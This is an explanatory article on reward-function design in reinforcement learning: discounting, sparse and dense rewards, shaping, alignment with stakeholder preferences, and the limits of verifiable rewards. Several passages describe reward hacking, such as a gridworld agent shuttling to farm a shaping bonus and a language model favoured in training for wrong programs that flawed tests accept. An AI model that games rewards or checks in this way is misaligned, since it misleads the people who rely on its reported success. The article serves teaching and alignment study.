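# Reward functions and stakeholder preferences: why hand-designed rewards can diverge from what people want

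## Reinforcement learning and the place of the reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trying actions and receiving a number, called the reward, after each one. The rule that produces the reward is the reward function. Training adjusts the program to make its total reward as large as possible. Engineers have used the method to play Go and poker, to cool data centres and to fine-tune language models. Often a person writes the reward function by hand, and the training process then has no other information about what that person wants. Reward design means writing the function so that behaviour people would choose earns a high total and behaviour they would reject earns a low one.

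### Agents, policies and trajectories

The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes how the two interact in a loop. The agent observes the environment's current state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, and the loop starts again. It may end when a game is won or a robot falls over, or run indefinitely, as in traffic control.

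*How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, gives some simple examples. In a gridworld, a board of square cells with a goal in one of them, the state is the agent's cell, an action is a move in one of four directions, and the reward is −1 for every move until the agent reaches the goal. In a board game, the state is the position on the board, an action is a legal move, and the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Choosing a reward is harder for a robot arm. The agent observes the positions and velocities of the joints and a camera image, and each action sets an acceleration for every joint, but there is no obvious reward until somebody decides what the arm is for.

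Supervised learning trains a program on examples labeled with the right answers. Reinforcement learning differs mainly in that nobody shows the agent the correct action. The agent finds out only how much reward followed what it did, and its own choices determine which situations it learns about.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability of each possible action in each state. A trajectory is one complete run of behaviour, written as a sequence of states and actions. The same policy can produce many trajectories because both the choice of actions and the environment may be partly random.

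### Return and the discount factor

The quantity that training tries to make large is the return, the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Most versions reduce the weight of later rewards by a discount factor, written $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. For a trajectory $\tau$ with rewards $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_T$ the return is

$$G(\tau) = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1}.$$

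Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 for each of two moves along a corridor and gains 10 on its third move, when it hands over the parcel. With a discount factor of 0.9 the return is

$$G = -1 + 0.9 \times (-1) + 0.9^2 \times 10 = -1 - 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2.$$

Now suppose the robot could instead earn 2 on each of three steps by doing a minor chore near its starting point. That trajectory returns $2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42$, which is less than the delivery returns. With a discount factor of 0.5, the delivery returns only 1.0 and the chore returns 3.5, so the order of the two trajectories reverses even though the rewards are the same. Anyone who judges a reward function therefore has to consider the discount factor too.

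Summing rewards over time lets an agent learn to accept a loss now for a gain later. Bista's example is a drone that provides network coverage to a crowd while its battery runs down. Staying over the crowd earns the most reward immediately, but flying off to recharge may earn more over the whole mission.

Because trajectories depend partly on chance, one run is not enough to judge a policy. The usual measure is the expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G(\tau)]$, the average return over all trajectories the policy $\pi$ might produce, weighted by their probability. Without discounting, the expected return in Knox's game with −1 per move is minus the average number of moves needed to reach the goal. In the game with 1 for a win, it is the probability of winning.

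Training is then a search for a policy with a high expected return. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) describe many learning algorithms as alternating between estimating, from experience, how well one or more policies perform and using that estimate to choose a new policy. The estimate is the mean return over a batch of trajectories. To find better policies, the agent must also explore by taking actions that do not currently look best. Control engineers minimise a cost instead of maximising a return, so most of what applies to a reward function also applies to a cost function with the sign reversed. Economists use the term "utility" for much the same thing.

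### The task metric and the reward used in training

People usually have a measure of success in mind before anyone writes a reward, such as whether the parcel arrived or how many games the program won. This measure, called the task metric, scores a whole trajectory and can differ from the reward that the agent trains on. In the field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise using the reward to tell the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Following this advice would make the reward match the task metric, but Booth, Knox and colleagues observe in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that designers seldom do so.

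Their own test problem shows how the two can differ. In Hungry-Thirsty, which Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced in 2009, an agent moves on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking counts for nothing in itself. For a version of the task that runs on without end, Singh and his co-authors found that the best-performing reward function was nonetheless one that pays for it:

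| Situation | Task metric, per step | Best-performing reward, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The difference of 0.04 between the first two rows gives a hungry agent a reason to drink before it has discovered that drinking makes eating possible. The last two rows are equal under the metric, but the reward is twice as high in one as in the other. Designers use this kind of reward function, known as a proxy reward, in place of the true objective, which it only approximates. Sometimes they have no choice because, as Booth and colleagues note, some task metrics cannot be rewritten as a reward for single steps.

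### Sparse and dense rewards

A reward that matches the task metric is often sparse. It is typically 1 on success and 0 otherwise, so nearly every step has a reward of 0. A dense reward gives informative feedback much more often, for example by rewarding each metre of progress towards a destination.

Learning from a sparse reward is hard for two reasons. First, an untrained agent may almost never succeed, and if all its attempts score 0, the scores don't show which attempts were better. Second, when the agent does succeed, it has to work out which of its actions led to the success, a problem researchers call credit assignment. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 18,000 actions in a half-hour drive. If the only reward comes on arrival, the agent has to evaluate all of those actions from a single number. Knox and colleagues see the delay in reward as part of the reason designers of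 driving agents are tempted to add more terms to the reward function.

In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how rare success affects training. They trained a model to solve puzzles by generating videos of the solutions. For each puzzle, the model generated a group of videos (16 in the main experiments), and training made the higher-scoring videos in the group more likely. With a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, success on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. Success barely changed on FlowFree, a puzzle in which the player joins pairs of coloured dots with paths that may not overlap, going from 2.4% to 2.5%.

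If every FlowFree attempt had the same independent 2.4% chance of success, about two-thirds of groups of 16 attempts would contain no success, and a group with identical scores provides no training signal. The true share is probably higher, since successes will cluster on the easy puzzles. On mazes, a group with 16 identical scores would be very rare.

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues used a dense reward, which gives partial credit. With it, success on FlowFree reached 7.9%, which is still low but about three times the starting rate. On mazes, the final rate was 72.2%, about the same as with the sparse reward. These results support using dense rewards only for tasks where the agent rarely succeeds at first.

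Partial credit also required decisions that the sparse reward had not. The FlowFree reward is a weighted sum of four measurements. The largest weight, 0.35, is for keeping the original dots in place, which a video can do without connecting any of them. Valid paths between dots, which a solver has to produce, have a weight of 0.15.

Extra terms of this sort are known as reward shaping, and they can mislead the agent. The simplest is a reward for getting closer to the goal. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) recommends it as a reasonable answer to sparse rewards, but warns that it can create artificial local optima, where every small change looks worse although a much better option exists elsewhere. For example, a robot behind a wall has to first move further from the goal to get around the wall.

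Dense rewards do not guarantee fast learning. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) compared two reward functions that each gave every state its own value, and one did much worse. The better one made all the intermediate rewards negative so that the agent would not prefer them to reaching the goal.

Training language models on human feedback works even though the reward usually arrives only at the end of the text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives two reasons. The algorithm converts the final score into a signal for the earlier steps, and the score itself is typically informative and accurate. The second reason seems more important here, because a late reward is easier to cope with than one that is almost always zero. A mediocre answer can get a middling score, whereas a nearly solved FlowFree puzzle gets the same 0 as a hopeless one.

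### The stakeholder and the practitioner

Reward design involves two roles. The stakeholder is the person whose preferences the agent's behaviour should satisfy, often an expert in the task such as a plant operator or a doctor. The practitioner writes or selects the reward function and trains the agent. In real applications, according to *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), the stakeholder usually knows the task but not reinforcement learning, and so expresses preferences, constraints or desired outcomes that the practitioner has to turn into a function. In a research laboratory, one person may fill both roles. Other settings have many stakeholders. For a self-driving car, Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, nearby pedestrians and cyclists, and society at large, whose interests may be weighted differently from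 one region to the next.

Preferences can get lost at several points between a stakeholder and the reward designer. Stakeholders leave some unstated because they seem too obvious to mention, and others have no matching measurement. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) restate the instructions "drive safely" and "drive smoothly" as minimising collisions and passenger discomfort, then look for quantities that a computer could record. For collisions, they propose peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). This is a sensible proxy, but a car that brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian also produces a high peak, and a stakeholder would want the car to brake that way.

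*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a structured conversation between a stakeholder and a facilitator, both played by language models, to translate preferences into a reward function. The two identify objectives people may have and check which ones can be measured from the agent's observations. The conversation ends with a short piece of code for each feature of the reward. An objective that can't be measured from those observations can't enter the reward directly, however much the stakeholder cares about it.

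The features then need weights. Trip time is measured in seconds and tolls in dollars, but a reward is a single number, so someone has to decide how many seconds of delay are as bad as one dollar. A stakeholder may never have thought about this trade-off. If the practitioner picks a number that makes training go well, the reward reflects the practitioner's trade-off instead of the stakeholder's.

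Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, asked people without AI expertise to specify behaviour in simple tasks, either with a reward function or by describing the end state they wanted. The participants strongly preferred describing goals but were about as accurate with rewards, which is evidence against the idea that only specialists can write reward functions. The result is less informative about what gets lost when one person writes a reward function for another, because success meant reproducing a given target behaviour, so participants did not have to find out what someone else wanted.

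Whoever writes it, and however densely it pays, a reward function raises the same question: does it rank behaviours as the stakeholder would?

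## What it means for a reward function to preserve preferences

A reward function preserves a person's preferences when it ranks possible behaviours in the same order as that person would. Researchers call this reward alignment. *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment* (Muslimani, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) defined it as the process of designing rewards that preserve a stakeholder's preferences. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the extent to which a reward function preserves those preferences. The later definition is better suited to evaluating a reward function because it makes alignment a matter of degree and applies regardless of how the designer arrived at the function.

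Knox describes a perfectly aligned reward function as one that ranks all outcomes, and all lotteries over outcomes, exactly as the stakeholder does. An outcome here is a trajectory reduced to what people care about, such as who won the game or how long the trip took.

Both definitions assume that the stakeholder has a preference ordering. Muslimani and colleagues also assume that this ordering is transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C. People sometimes break this rule. They also sometimes state preferences that differ from what they want, and a reward function that matches those stated preferences is not aligned with what they want.

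### Ranking trajectories and lotteries

A reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ together rank trajectories by their returns. Trajectory $\tau_A$ ranks at least as high as $\tau_B$ when

$$G(\tau_A) \ge G(\tau_B).$$

Because chance affects which trajectory a policy produces, choosing a policy amounts to choosing a lottery over trajectories, which researchers call a trajectory distribution and write as $\eta$. The reward function ranks these by expected return, so $\eta_A$ ranks at least as high as $\eta_B$ when

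$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \eta_A}[G(\tau)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \eta_B}[G(\tau)].$$

An example that appears both in Knox's slides and in the 2025 paper shows why it isn't enough to rank single outcomes correctly. A car can arrive safely, stay parked or crash. The reward function gives these trajectories returns of 10, 0 and −50, which is the order nearly anyone would choose. Now consider a way of driving that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its expected return is

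$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 9 - 5 = 4.$$

Since 4 is more than 0, the reward function ranks this way of driving above leaving the car parked. Most people would rather stay at home than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash. Although the function's ranking differs from theirs on only one of the six pairs among the four options, an agent trained on it would set off.

To find how much risk the reward function tolerates, let $q$ be the probability of a crash and $C$ the return of a crash. Driving and parking tie when

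$$(1-q) \times 10 + q\,C = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad q = \frac{10}{10 - C}.$$

With $C = -50$ this gives $q = 10/60 = 1/6$. An agent that maximises expected return will drive whenever the chance of a crash is below about 17%. The same equation gives the crash value that a stakeholder's tolerance requires:

| Return of a crash | Crash risk at which driving and parking tie |
|---|---|
| −1 | 10 in 11 |
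| −50 | 1 in 6 |
| −90 | 1 in 10 |
| −990 | 1 in 100 |
| −9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A reward function that rejects a 10% risk of a crash has to score the crash below −90. One that rejects a one-in-a-million risk has to score it below roughly −10 million, a penalty a million times as large as the reward for arriving. Few designers would choose that number by asking how bad a crash feels compared with a successful trip.

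Every row of the table ranks the three certain outcomes correctly. A crash value of −1 also ranks them correctly, but it gives a car that crashes on nine trips out of ten an expected return of $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, which still places it above a parked car. The order of the certain outcomes determines only the sign of the crash value, so preferences over lotteries are needed to determine its size.

This calculation relies on the continuity axiom of utility theory. The axiom holds that if a person ranks C above B and B above A, there is some probability $p$ at which the person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability $p$ and A otherwise. Knox and colleagues, who apply the axiom to driving, call $p$ the indifference point. In the example it is 5/6, because a return of 0 lies five-sixths of the way from −50 to 10. A designer can also work backward, asking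 the stakeholder what crash risk would make them leave the car where it is and then solving for the crash value. People may struggle to name a figure, but the question is realistic, since drivers sometimes refuse to go out in severe weather, as Knox and colleagues note.

One practical objection to very large penalties is that an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn not to drive, stay parked, and never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or adding a temporary reward that softens the crash penalty at first and restores it to full size as the driving improves. They argue against making the softer penalty permanent, because the reward function describes the task, which does not change with the agent's skill, and a penalty mild enough for a beginner is too mild for a fully trained agent.

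The discount factor also changes the tolerated risk. Suppose the car makes ten decisions a second and receives either the 10 on arrival after 60 seconds or the −50 at a crash after 30 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, the arrival loses far more of its value than the earlier crash does, and the break-even risk falls from 1 in 6 to about 1 in 100. If crashes tended to come late and rewards early, discounting would raise the break-even risk instead.

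### How much agreement is enough

Perfect agreement about every lottery is a demanding standard, and many uses can do with less. The loosest standard in common use concerns only the best policy. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call a robot exactly value aligned with a human if the robot's policy is optimal under the human's own reward function. They also define an approximate version. Write $V^{\pi}_R(s)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ under the human's reward $R$, and $V^{*}_R(s)$ for the highest expected return that any policy can reach from there. The policy is $\varepsilon$-value aligned if

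$$V^{*}_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

so that the human never loses more than $\varepsilon$ by leaving the robot in charge.

A robot that maximises its own reward function $R'$ is exactly aligned only if every policy optimal under $R'$ is also optimal under the human's reward function $R$. Sharing one optimal policy isn't enough. A reward function that is always 0 makes every policy optimal, including the one the human wants, so a robot trained on it could do anything.

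Brown and colleagues turn this condition into what they call a driver's test, a small set of questions that separates aligned robots from misaligned ones. It assumes that the human's reward and the robot's are both weighted sums of the same features. For each state, the tester pairs an action that is optimal for the human with one that isn't. The tester then calculates how much of each feature the robot can expect to accumulate after each action if it behaves as the human would want from then on. The robot's weights must give the optimal action the higher total, so each pair puts one linear inequality on the weights. A robot that satisfies all of the inequalities is aligned. The same test works for any robot with those features, and the tester doesn't have to calculate what each robot would do. If the robot can't report its weights, the tester can ask which of two trajectories it prefers.

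Passing the test shows that the robot's best behaviour is acceptable in one particular environment. The driving reward with a crash value of −50 would pass on a road where the car can learn to drive without crashing, because crash-free driving ranks highest under both the reward function and the passengers' preferences. It would fail on an icy road where even the best achievable driving crashes 10% of the time.

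Even when a reward function and people rank the same policy best, the reward function can misrank the policies the agent uses before finding it. Early in training, the car might crash on one trip in ten. The reward function gives this policy a higher return than staying parked, so training will push the car towards driving when people would want it kept off the road. This does no harm in a simulator. Muslimani and colleagues argue that lifetime performance is what counts for an agent that learns while in use, and that definitions based only on optimal policies are therefore too narrow. Their argument also applies to simulators if training stops early, as it often does, because people then get an imperfect policy, and which one they get depends on how the reward function ranks the imperfect policies.

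One of Knox's gridworld rewards shows that two reward functions can have the same best policy but rank other behaviour differently. The first function gives −1 for every move. Knox's alternative gives 0 for a move towards the goal and −1 for any other move. From a start four cells away, both give the highest return to an agent that walks straight to the goal. An agent that bumps into the edge of the board three times arrives after seven moves, and one that steps away from the goal twice arrives after eight. With −1 per move, their returns are −7 and −8, so the quicker run ranks higher. With the alternative, their returns are −3 and −2, so the slower run ranks higher.

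The two rewards' agreement on the best policy is also fragile. Knox asks what happens if somebody moves the goal, or if the designer was mistaken about which moves lead to it. The reward of −1 per move still describes the task in both cases. The alternative encodes the designer's own solution, so an agent trained on it will follow that solution even when it is wrong.

A stricter standard is that the reward function must rank all policies as the stakeholder does. This handles early stopping and learning during use, but it still depends on the environment, because policies can produce only the lotteries that the environment allows. Suppose driving on a dry road always carries a 1% risk of a crash, and the only choice is how often to drive. A crash value of −50 makes each trip worth 9.4, and a crash value of −500 makes it worth 4.9. More driving is better under either value, so the two rank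 every policy identically. If the road freezes and the risk rises to 10%, a trip is worth 4 under the first value and −41 under the second. A stakeholder whose preferences fit −500 would therefore have seen no disagreement with a reward function that used −50 until the road froze.

Only agreement about all trajectory distributions rules this out, because these include lotteries that no policy can currently produce. Similarly, the 2025 paper defines alignment over trajectory distributions partly because some of them come from agents that act on their memory of earlier events, and no policy that depends only on the current state can reproduce them. The wider standard is also useful in interviews, since a stakeholder can answer a question about a hypothetical 10% risk without anyone building a car that poses it.

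Which of these standards a reward function must meet depends on its use. Preserving the best policy is enough when the environment is fixed, training reliably finds the optimum and mistakes during training harm nobody, as when a program learns a board game by playing against itself. The reward for a robot that learns in a warehouse must preserve at least the ranking of policies. If the conditions of use are uncertain, or rare disasters matter, the reward must preserve the ranking of lotteries.

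No one can ask a stakeholder about every lottery, so people check a sample. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward function as human-aligned if it gives the preferred trajectory the higher return in every pair the person has labelled. How strict this definition is depends on which pairs were labelled. If the labels cover only safe arrival, parking and a crash, any crash value below 0 meets the definition, whether it is −1 or −10 million. The 2025 paper's Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which scores partial agreement, also depends on which pairs are sampled.

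### Changes that leave the ranking intact

Designers often change a reward function to make training easier, and some changes don't affect how it ranks behaviours. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every expected return by that number, so the ranking stays the same. For example, returns of 10, 0 and −50 represent the same preferences as returns of 1, 0 and −5.

For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, this means that only the proportions between the weights matter. Shi and Knox use this to reduce the work of fitting weights to a person's answers. With $n$ features, there are only $n-1$ independent quantities to find, so if the only features are trip time and tolls, there is just one.

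All rewards have to be multiplied by the same number. Some algorithms instead clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range. Knox gives the example of −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for reaching the destination. Clipping to the range from −1 to 1 changes the collision reward to −1, which raises the crash risk at which driving and parking have the same expected reward from about one in a million to one in two.

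If behaviour continues forever, adding a constant $\beta$ to the reward at every step raises every return by the same amount, $\beta/(1-\gamma)$, and so preserves their order. If runs can end at different times, longer runs collect the constant more often, which can change their order. In the gridworld, adding 2 to the reward of −1 per move makes every move worth 1, and the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Knox states that, to keep the same optimal policies, all possible trajectories from each state must have the same length. Tasks that end on success or failure usually don't meet this condition.

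### Reward shaping

Reward shaping is the practice of adding rewards for intermediate behaviour. Knox and colleagues warn that a designer may see it speed up learning and not notice that the added rewards have changed the ranking of policies and lowered the best performance the agent can reach.

Some features, such as fuel cost, belong in a reward function because people care about them. Others are shaping terms, such as a penalty for changing lanes, which is a guess about how good drivers behave. If fuel cost has the right weight, an agent will use more fuel to avoid a collision, and people will be better off. But an agent can reduce a lane-change penalty by staying in its lane beside a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably, which adds risk without benefiting anyone.

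The reordering is easy to calculate in the gridworld. Each move earns −1, without discounting, plus a bonus if it is towards the goal. A bonus of 1 gives Knox's alternative reward. The next table shows the returns of four runs that start four cells from the goal. The last column uses a different bonus, which adds 3 for a move towards the goal and subtracts 3 for a move away from it.

| Run | −1 per move | Bonus of 1 for approaching | Bonus of 3 for approaching | 3 for approaching, −3 for retreating |
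|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal, 4 moves | −4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Three bumps into the edge, 7 moves | −7 | −3 | 5 | 5 |
| Two steps away, 8 moves | −8 | −2 | 10 | 4 |
| Ten steps away, 24 moves | −24 | −10 | 18 | −12 |

With a bonus of 1, the direct run still ranks first, but the middle two swap places. With a bonus of 3, the longest run ranks first. Stepping away and back subtracts 2 from the return for the moves and adds 3 for the bonus, so the agent gains 1 each time and has no reason ever to arrive. Any bonus above 2 has this effect. The bonus in the last column cancels out over a step away and back. Each return in that column is 12 higher than in the first, so the runs rank in the same order.

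That bonus is an instance of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that lack its form. The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state, and defines the new reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

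In the table, $\Phi$ is −3 times the distance to the goal and $\gamma$ is 1. To see why the order survives, add up the shaping terms along a trajectory through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \big(\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big).$$

Every term in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and only its two ends remain:

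$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the behaviour goes on forever, with a discount factor below 1 and a potential that stays within bounds, the first of these shrinks to nothing. The shaped return is then

$$G'(\tau) = G(\tau) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent's actions after the start don't affect the difference between the two returns. In the table, the start has a potential of −12, which accounts for the 12 extra points.

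When a run ends, the term for its final state remains, but the designer can remove it by setting the potential to 0 at every state where a run may stop. If a car's potential is its closeness to the destination and the designer forgets this step, a car that crashes just before arriving keeps almost all of its progress bonus, while a parked car gets none.

Ng and his co-authors proved that this kind of shaping preserves the set of best policies. For behaviour that never ends, Muslimani and colleagues extended the result to the ranking of all trajectory distributions that share a start-state distribution. Averaging the last equation over a trajectory distribution gives the original expected return minus the average potential of the start states. That average is the same for all of these distributions, so their ranking doesn't change. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that for any two trajectory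 distributions with different start-state distributions, some potential reverses their order.

In the gridworld, a direct run from four cells away takes four moves, and one from the neighbouring cell takes one. At −1 per move, the returns are −4 and −1. With the shaping from the last column, they are 8 and 2, so the longer run now ranks higher. This doesn't harm the agent, which can't choose where it starts, but it matters to anyone who shows a stakeholder recordings of different runs and compares their ranking with the returns. Muslimani and colleagues fixed the start state for this reason when they collected trajectories for such a ranking.

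The theorem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also has a converse: apart from positive rescaling, any change to the reward that isn't potential-based may produce worse policies unless the designer knows more about the environment. Some other bonuses are still harmless. The bonus of 1 in the table left the best run ranked first, and a designer who had worked through that gridworld could have used it to find the shortest route. But the designer would have had to show that the bonus was safe in that particular gridworld, which isn't necessary with a potential-based bonus.

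More changes to a reward function are acceptable if they only have to preserve optimal policies. *Policy Invariance* covers changes that do this in any environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends it by characterising all the transformations that do so in a given environment. The 2022 paper also catalogues which changes to a reward preserve other quantities computed from it, so a designer can check whether an ambiguity in the reward matters for the intended use.

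Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why potential-based shaping can help an agent learn even though it never changes what the agent should do. Many algorithms keep a running estimate, called a Q-value, of the return that follows each action in each state. Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without shaping whose initial Q-values are set from the potential. The designer's hints therefore act as a first guess about which states are promising, which the agent can correct through experience.

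## Why reward design is often treated as solved

Every standard in the previous section requires comparing the reward function with what a person wants. Practitioners often skip that comparison because, as Muslimani and colleagues put it, they assume that a well-defined reward is readily available. They can easily pick up this assumption from how researchers define problems, teach the subject and measure success. A well-known hypothesis about goals also seems to support it.

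### The reward in the problem statement

Formally, a reinforcement learning problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a starting distribution, a discount factor and a reward function. Algorithms start from this list, so the reward function can look like one more fact about the environment. But while a designer can discover a wrong transition probability by observing the environment, observation won't show that a crash penalty is too small, because the penalty describes what somebody wants.

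Textbooks say little about where the reward comes from. Knox and colleagues counted four paragraphs in Sutton and Barto's book on designing a reward when the designer doesn't already have a performance metric. They also reported in 2021 finding no research on measuring how well a reward function conforms to stakeholders' interests. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, found no comprehensive framework for validating a reward function apart from the manual checks that Knox and colleagues had proposed. A student could easily conclude that reward design is too simple to need a method.

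### Games and benchmarks

In some of the field's best-known problems, the reward is given. The rules of Go determine who has won, and a program that wins more often is better at Go. Lecture slides from McGill University list a Go-playing agent that maximises wins next to a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness, and describe rewards as a flexible representation of goals. But no rules define a clean kitchen, so the designer has to decide how much a spotless floor is worth if the robot scuffs a wall while cleaning. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier remark about how hard it is to put a dollar figure on such damage.

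A benchmark is a shared test problem, usually with the reward already in the code. Even a very simple benchmark can reward behaviour that a particular designer would reject. Abel and colleagues used a small gridworld from a standard AI textbook. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering a fire, and it slips with probability 0.35, moving at right angles to the direction it chose. They supposed the designer would accept only two policies, both extremely cautious. Under these policies, an agent next to the fire chooses a safe sideways move and waits for a slip to carry it forward.

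An algorithm then constructed a reward function that made those two policies optimal, and agents trained on it quickly learned one of them. Agents trained on the benchmark's own reward fell slightly short of matching those policies on average, because that reward makes different policies optimal. The gap was small, and the experimenters chose the designer's preferences. But rewards of +1 and −1 imply a tolerance for risk, as the crash penalty did in the driving example, and nobody had asked this designer about that tolerance.

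### Success in training

Practitioners have some reason to be pleased when an agent's return rises during training, but the return is calculated from the reward function whose quality is in doubt. In the gridworld with a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, an agent that shuttles back and forth for 100 moves collects 50 points, while one that walks straight to the goal collects 8. The return would therefore rise as the agent learned to shuttle.

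Watching the trained agent is more informative. Muslimani and colleagues call this the rollout method and list its drawbacks. Each candidate reward requires a full training run. The designer may also overfit the reward to one algorithm or one environment configuration. This is a risk of trial-and-error design, which Knox and colleagues found to be pervasive in driving research. The method also relies on evaluation happening outside training, so it poorly suits an agent that learns while in use.

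The method also does not show whether an agent behaves badly because the reward is wrong or because training failed. An agent may also behave well under a wrong reward because training stopped before the agent discovered the shuttling. In that case, a better algorithm would make the behaviour worse, and the practitioner would probably blame the algorithm.

### Answers that a program can check

Training language models on mathematics and code has given new support to the assumption that reward design is solved. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example against a known solution or a set of tests, and the result is the reward. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that being able to verify solutions is equivalent to being able to create a training environment. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says verifiability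 is the feature that best predicts whether a neural network can learn a task well. One of his requirements for a verifiable task is an automated process that rewards each attempt.

Other writers compare these checks with learned reward models, neural networks trained to predict human judgements. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that the key advantage of verifiable rewards is that they have no reward-model error. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training with such rewards, when the check is the goal "there's no gap to exploit".

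The condition in that last claim matters, since a check often differs from the goal. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, study checkers that accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho_0$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho_1$, whatever the answer looks like. A model that is right with probability $p$ then has an expected reward of

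$$p(1-\rho_1) + (1-p)\rho_0 = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,p.$$

If the false positive and false negative rates add up to less than 1, a model that is right more often still gets a higher expected reward. With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, raising accuracy from 50% to 60% raises the expected reward from 0.45 to 0.52. Random errors of this sort weaken the signal but don't change how models rank.

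Errors that depend on the answer are more serious. Suppose the tests for a programming task always accept a certain kind of wrong program. One model writes correct programs 70% of the time, and the tests catch all its mistakes, so its expected reward is 0.7. Another writes correct programs 50% of the time and the undetected kind of wrong program 40% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.9. Training will favour the second model, and the recorded pass rate will rise steadily.

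Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls in this way. They also show that what a developer observes during training is not enough, in general, to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Their remedy requires audits that check whether a sample of answers is really correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* does acknowledge this problem, describing it as the only way a verifiable reward can still fail.

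A reward can conflict with what people want even when the checker makes no mistakes. Suppose a model can answer a medical question or admit that it doesn't know, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.1, so it ranks above the admission, which gets 0. A doctor would usually rank them the other way round. The conflict arises because someone decided to give a wrong answer and no answer the same score.

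*What Broke & Why* concedes that a program mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness. Wei's first condition for a verifiable task is that everyone agrees on what good solutions are. When that condition holds, the hard part of reward design is already done, because a checker can apply an agreement about what counts as success well but can't produce one.

### The reward hypothesis

The most general reason for taking the reward as given is Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single reward signal. If this is true, every task has a reward function, and writing it down may seem like a detail.

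Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) go further in *Reward is enough*, proposing that maximising reward is enough to drive behaviour that shows the abilities studied as part of intelligence, including perception, language, social intelligence and generalisation. On this view, researchers don't need a separate objective for each ability. But the proposal concerns what an agent may become once it has a reward to maximise. Even if it is true, it doesn't help anyone decide what that reward should be, such as whether to set a crash penalty at 50 or 990.

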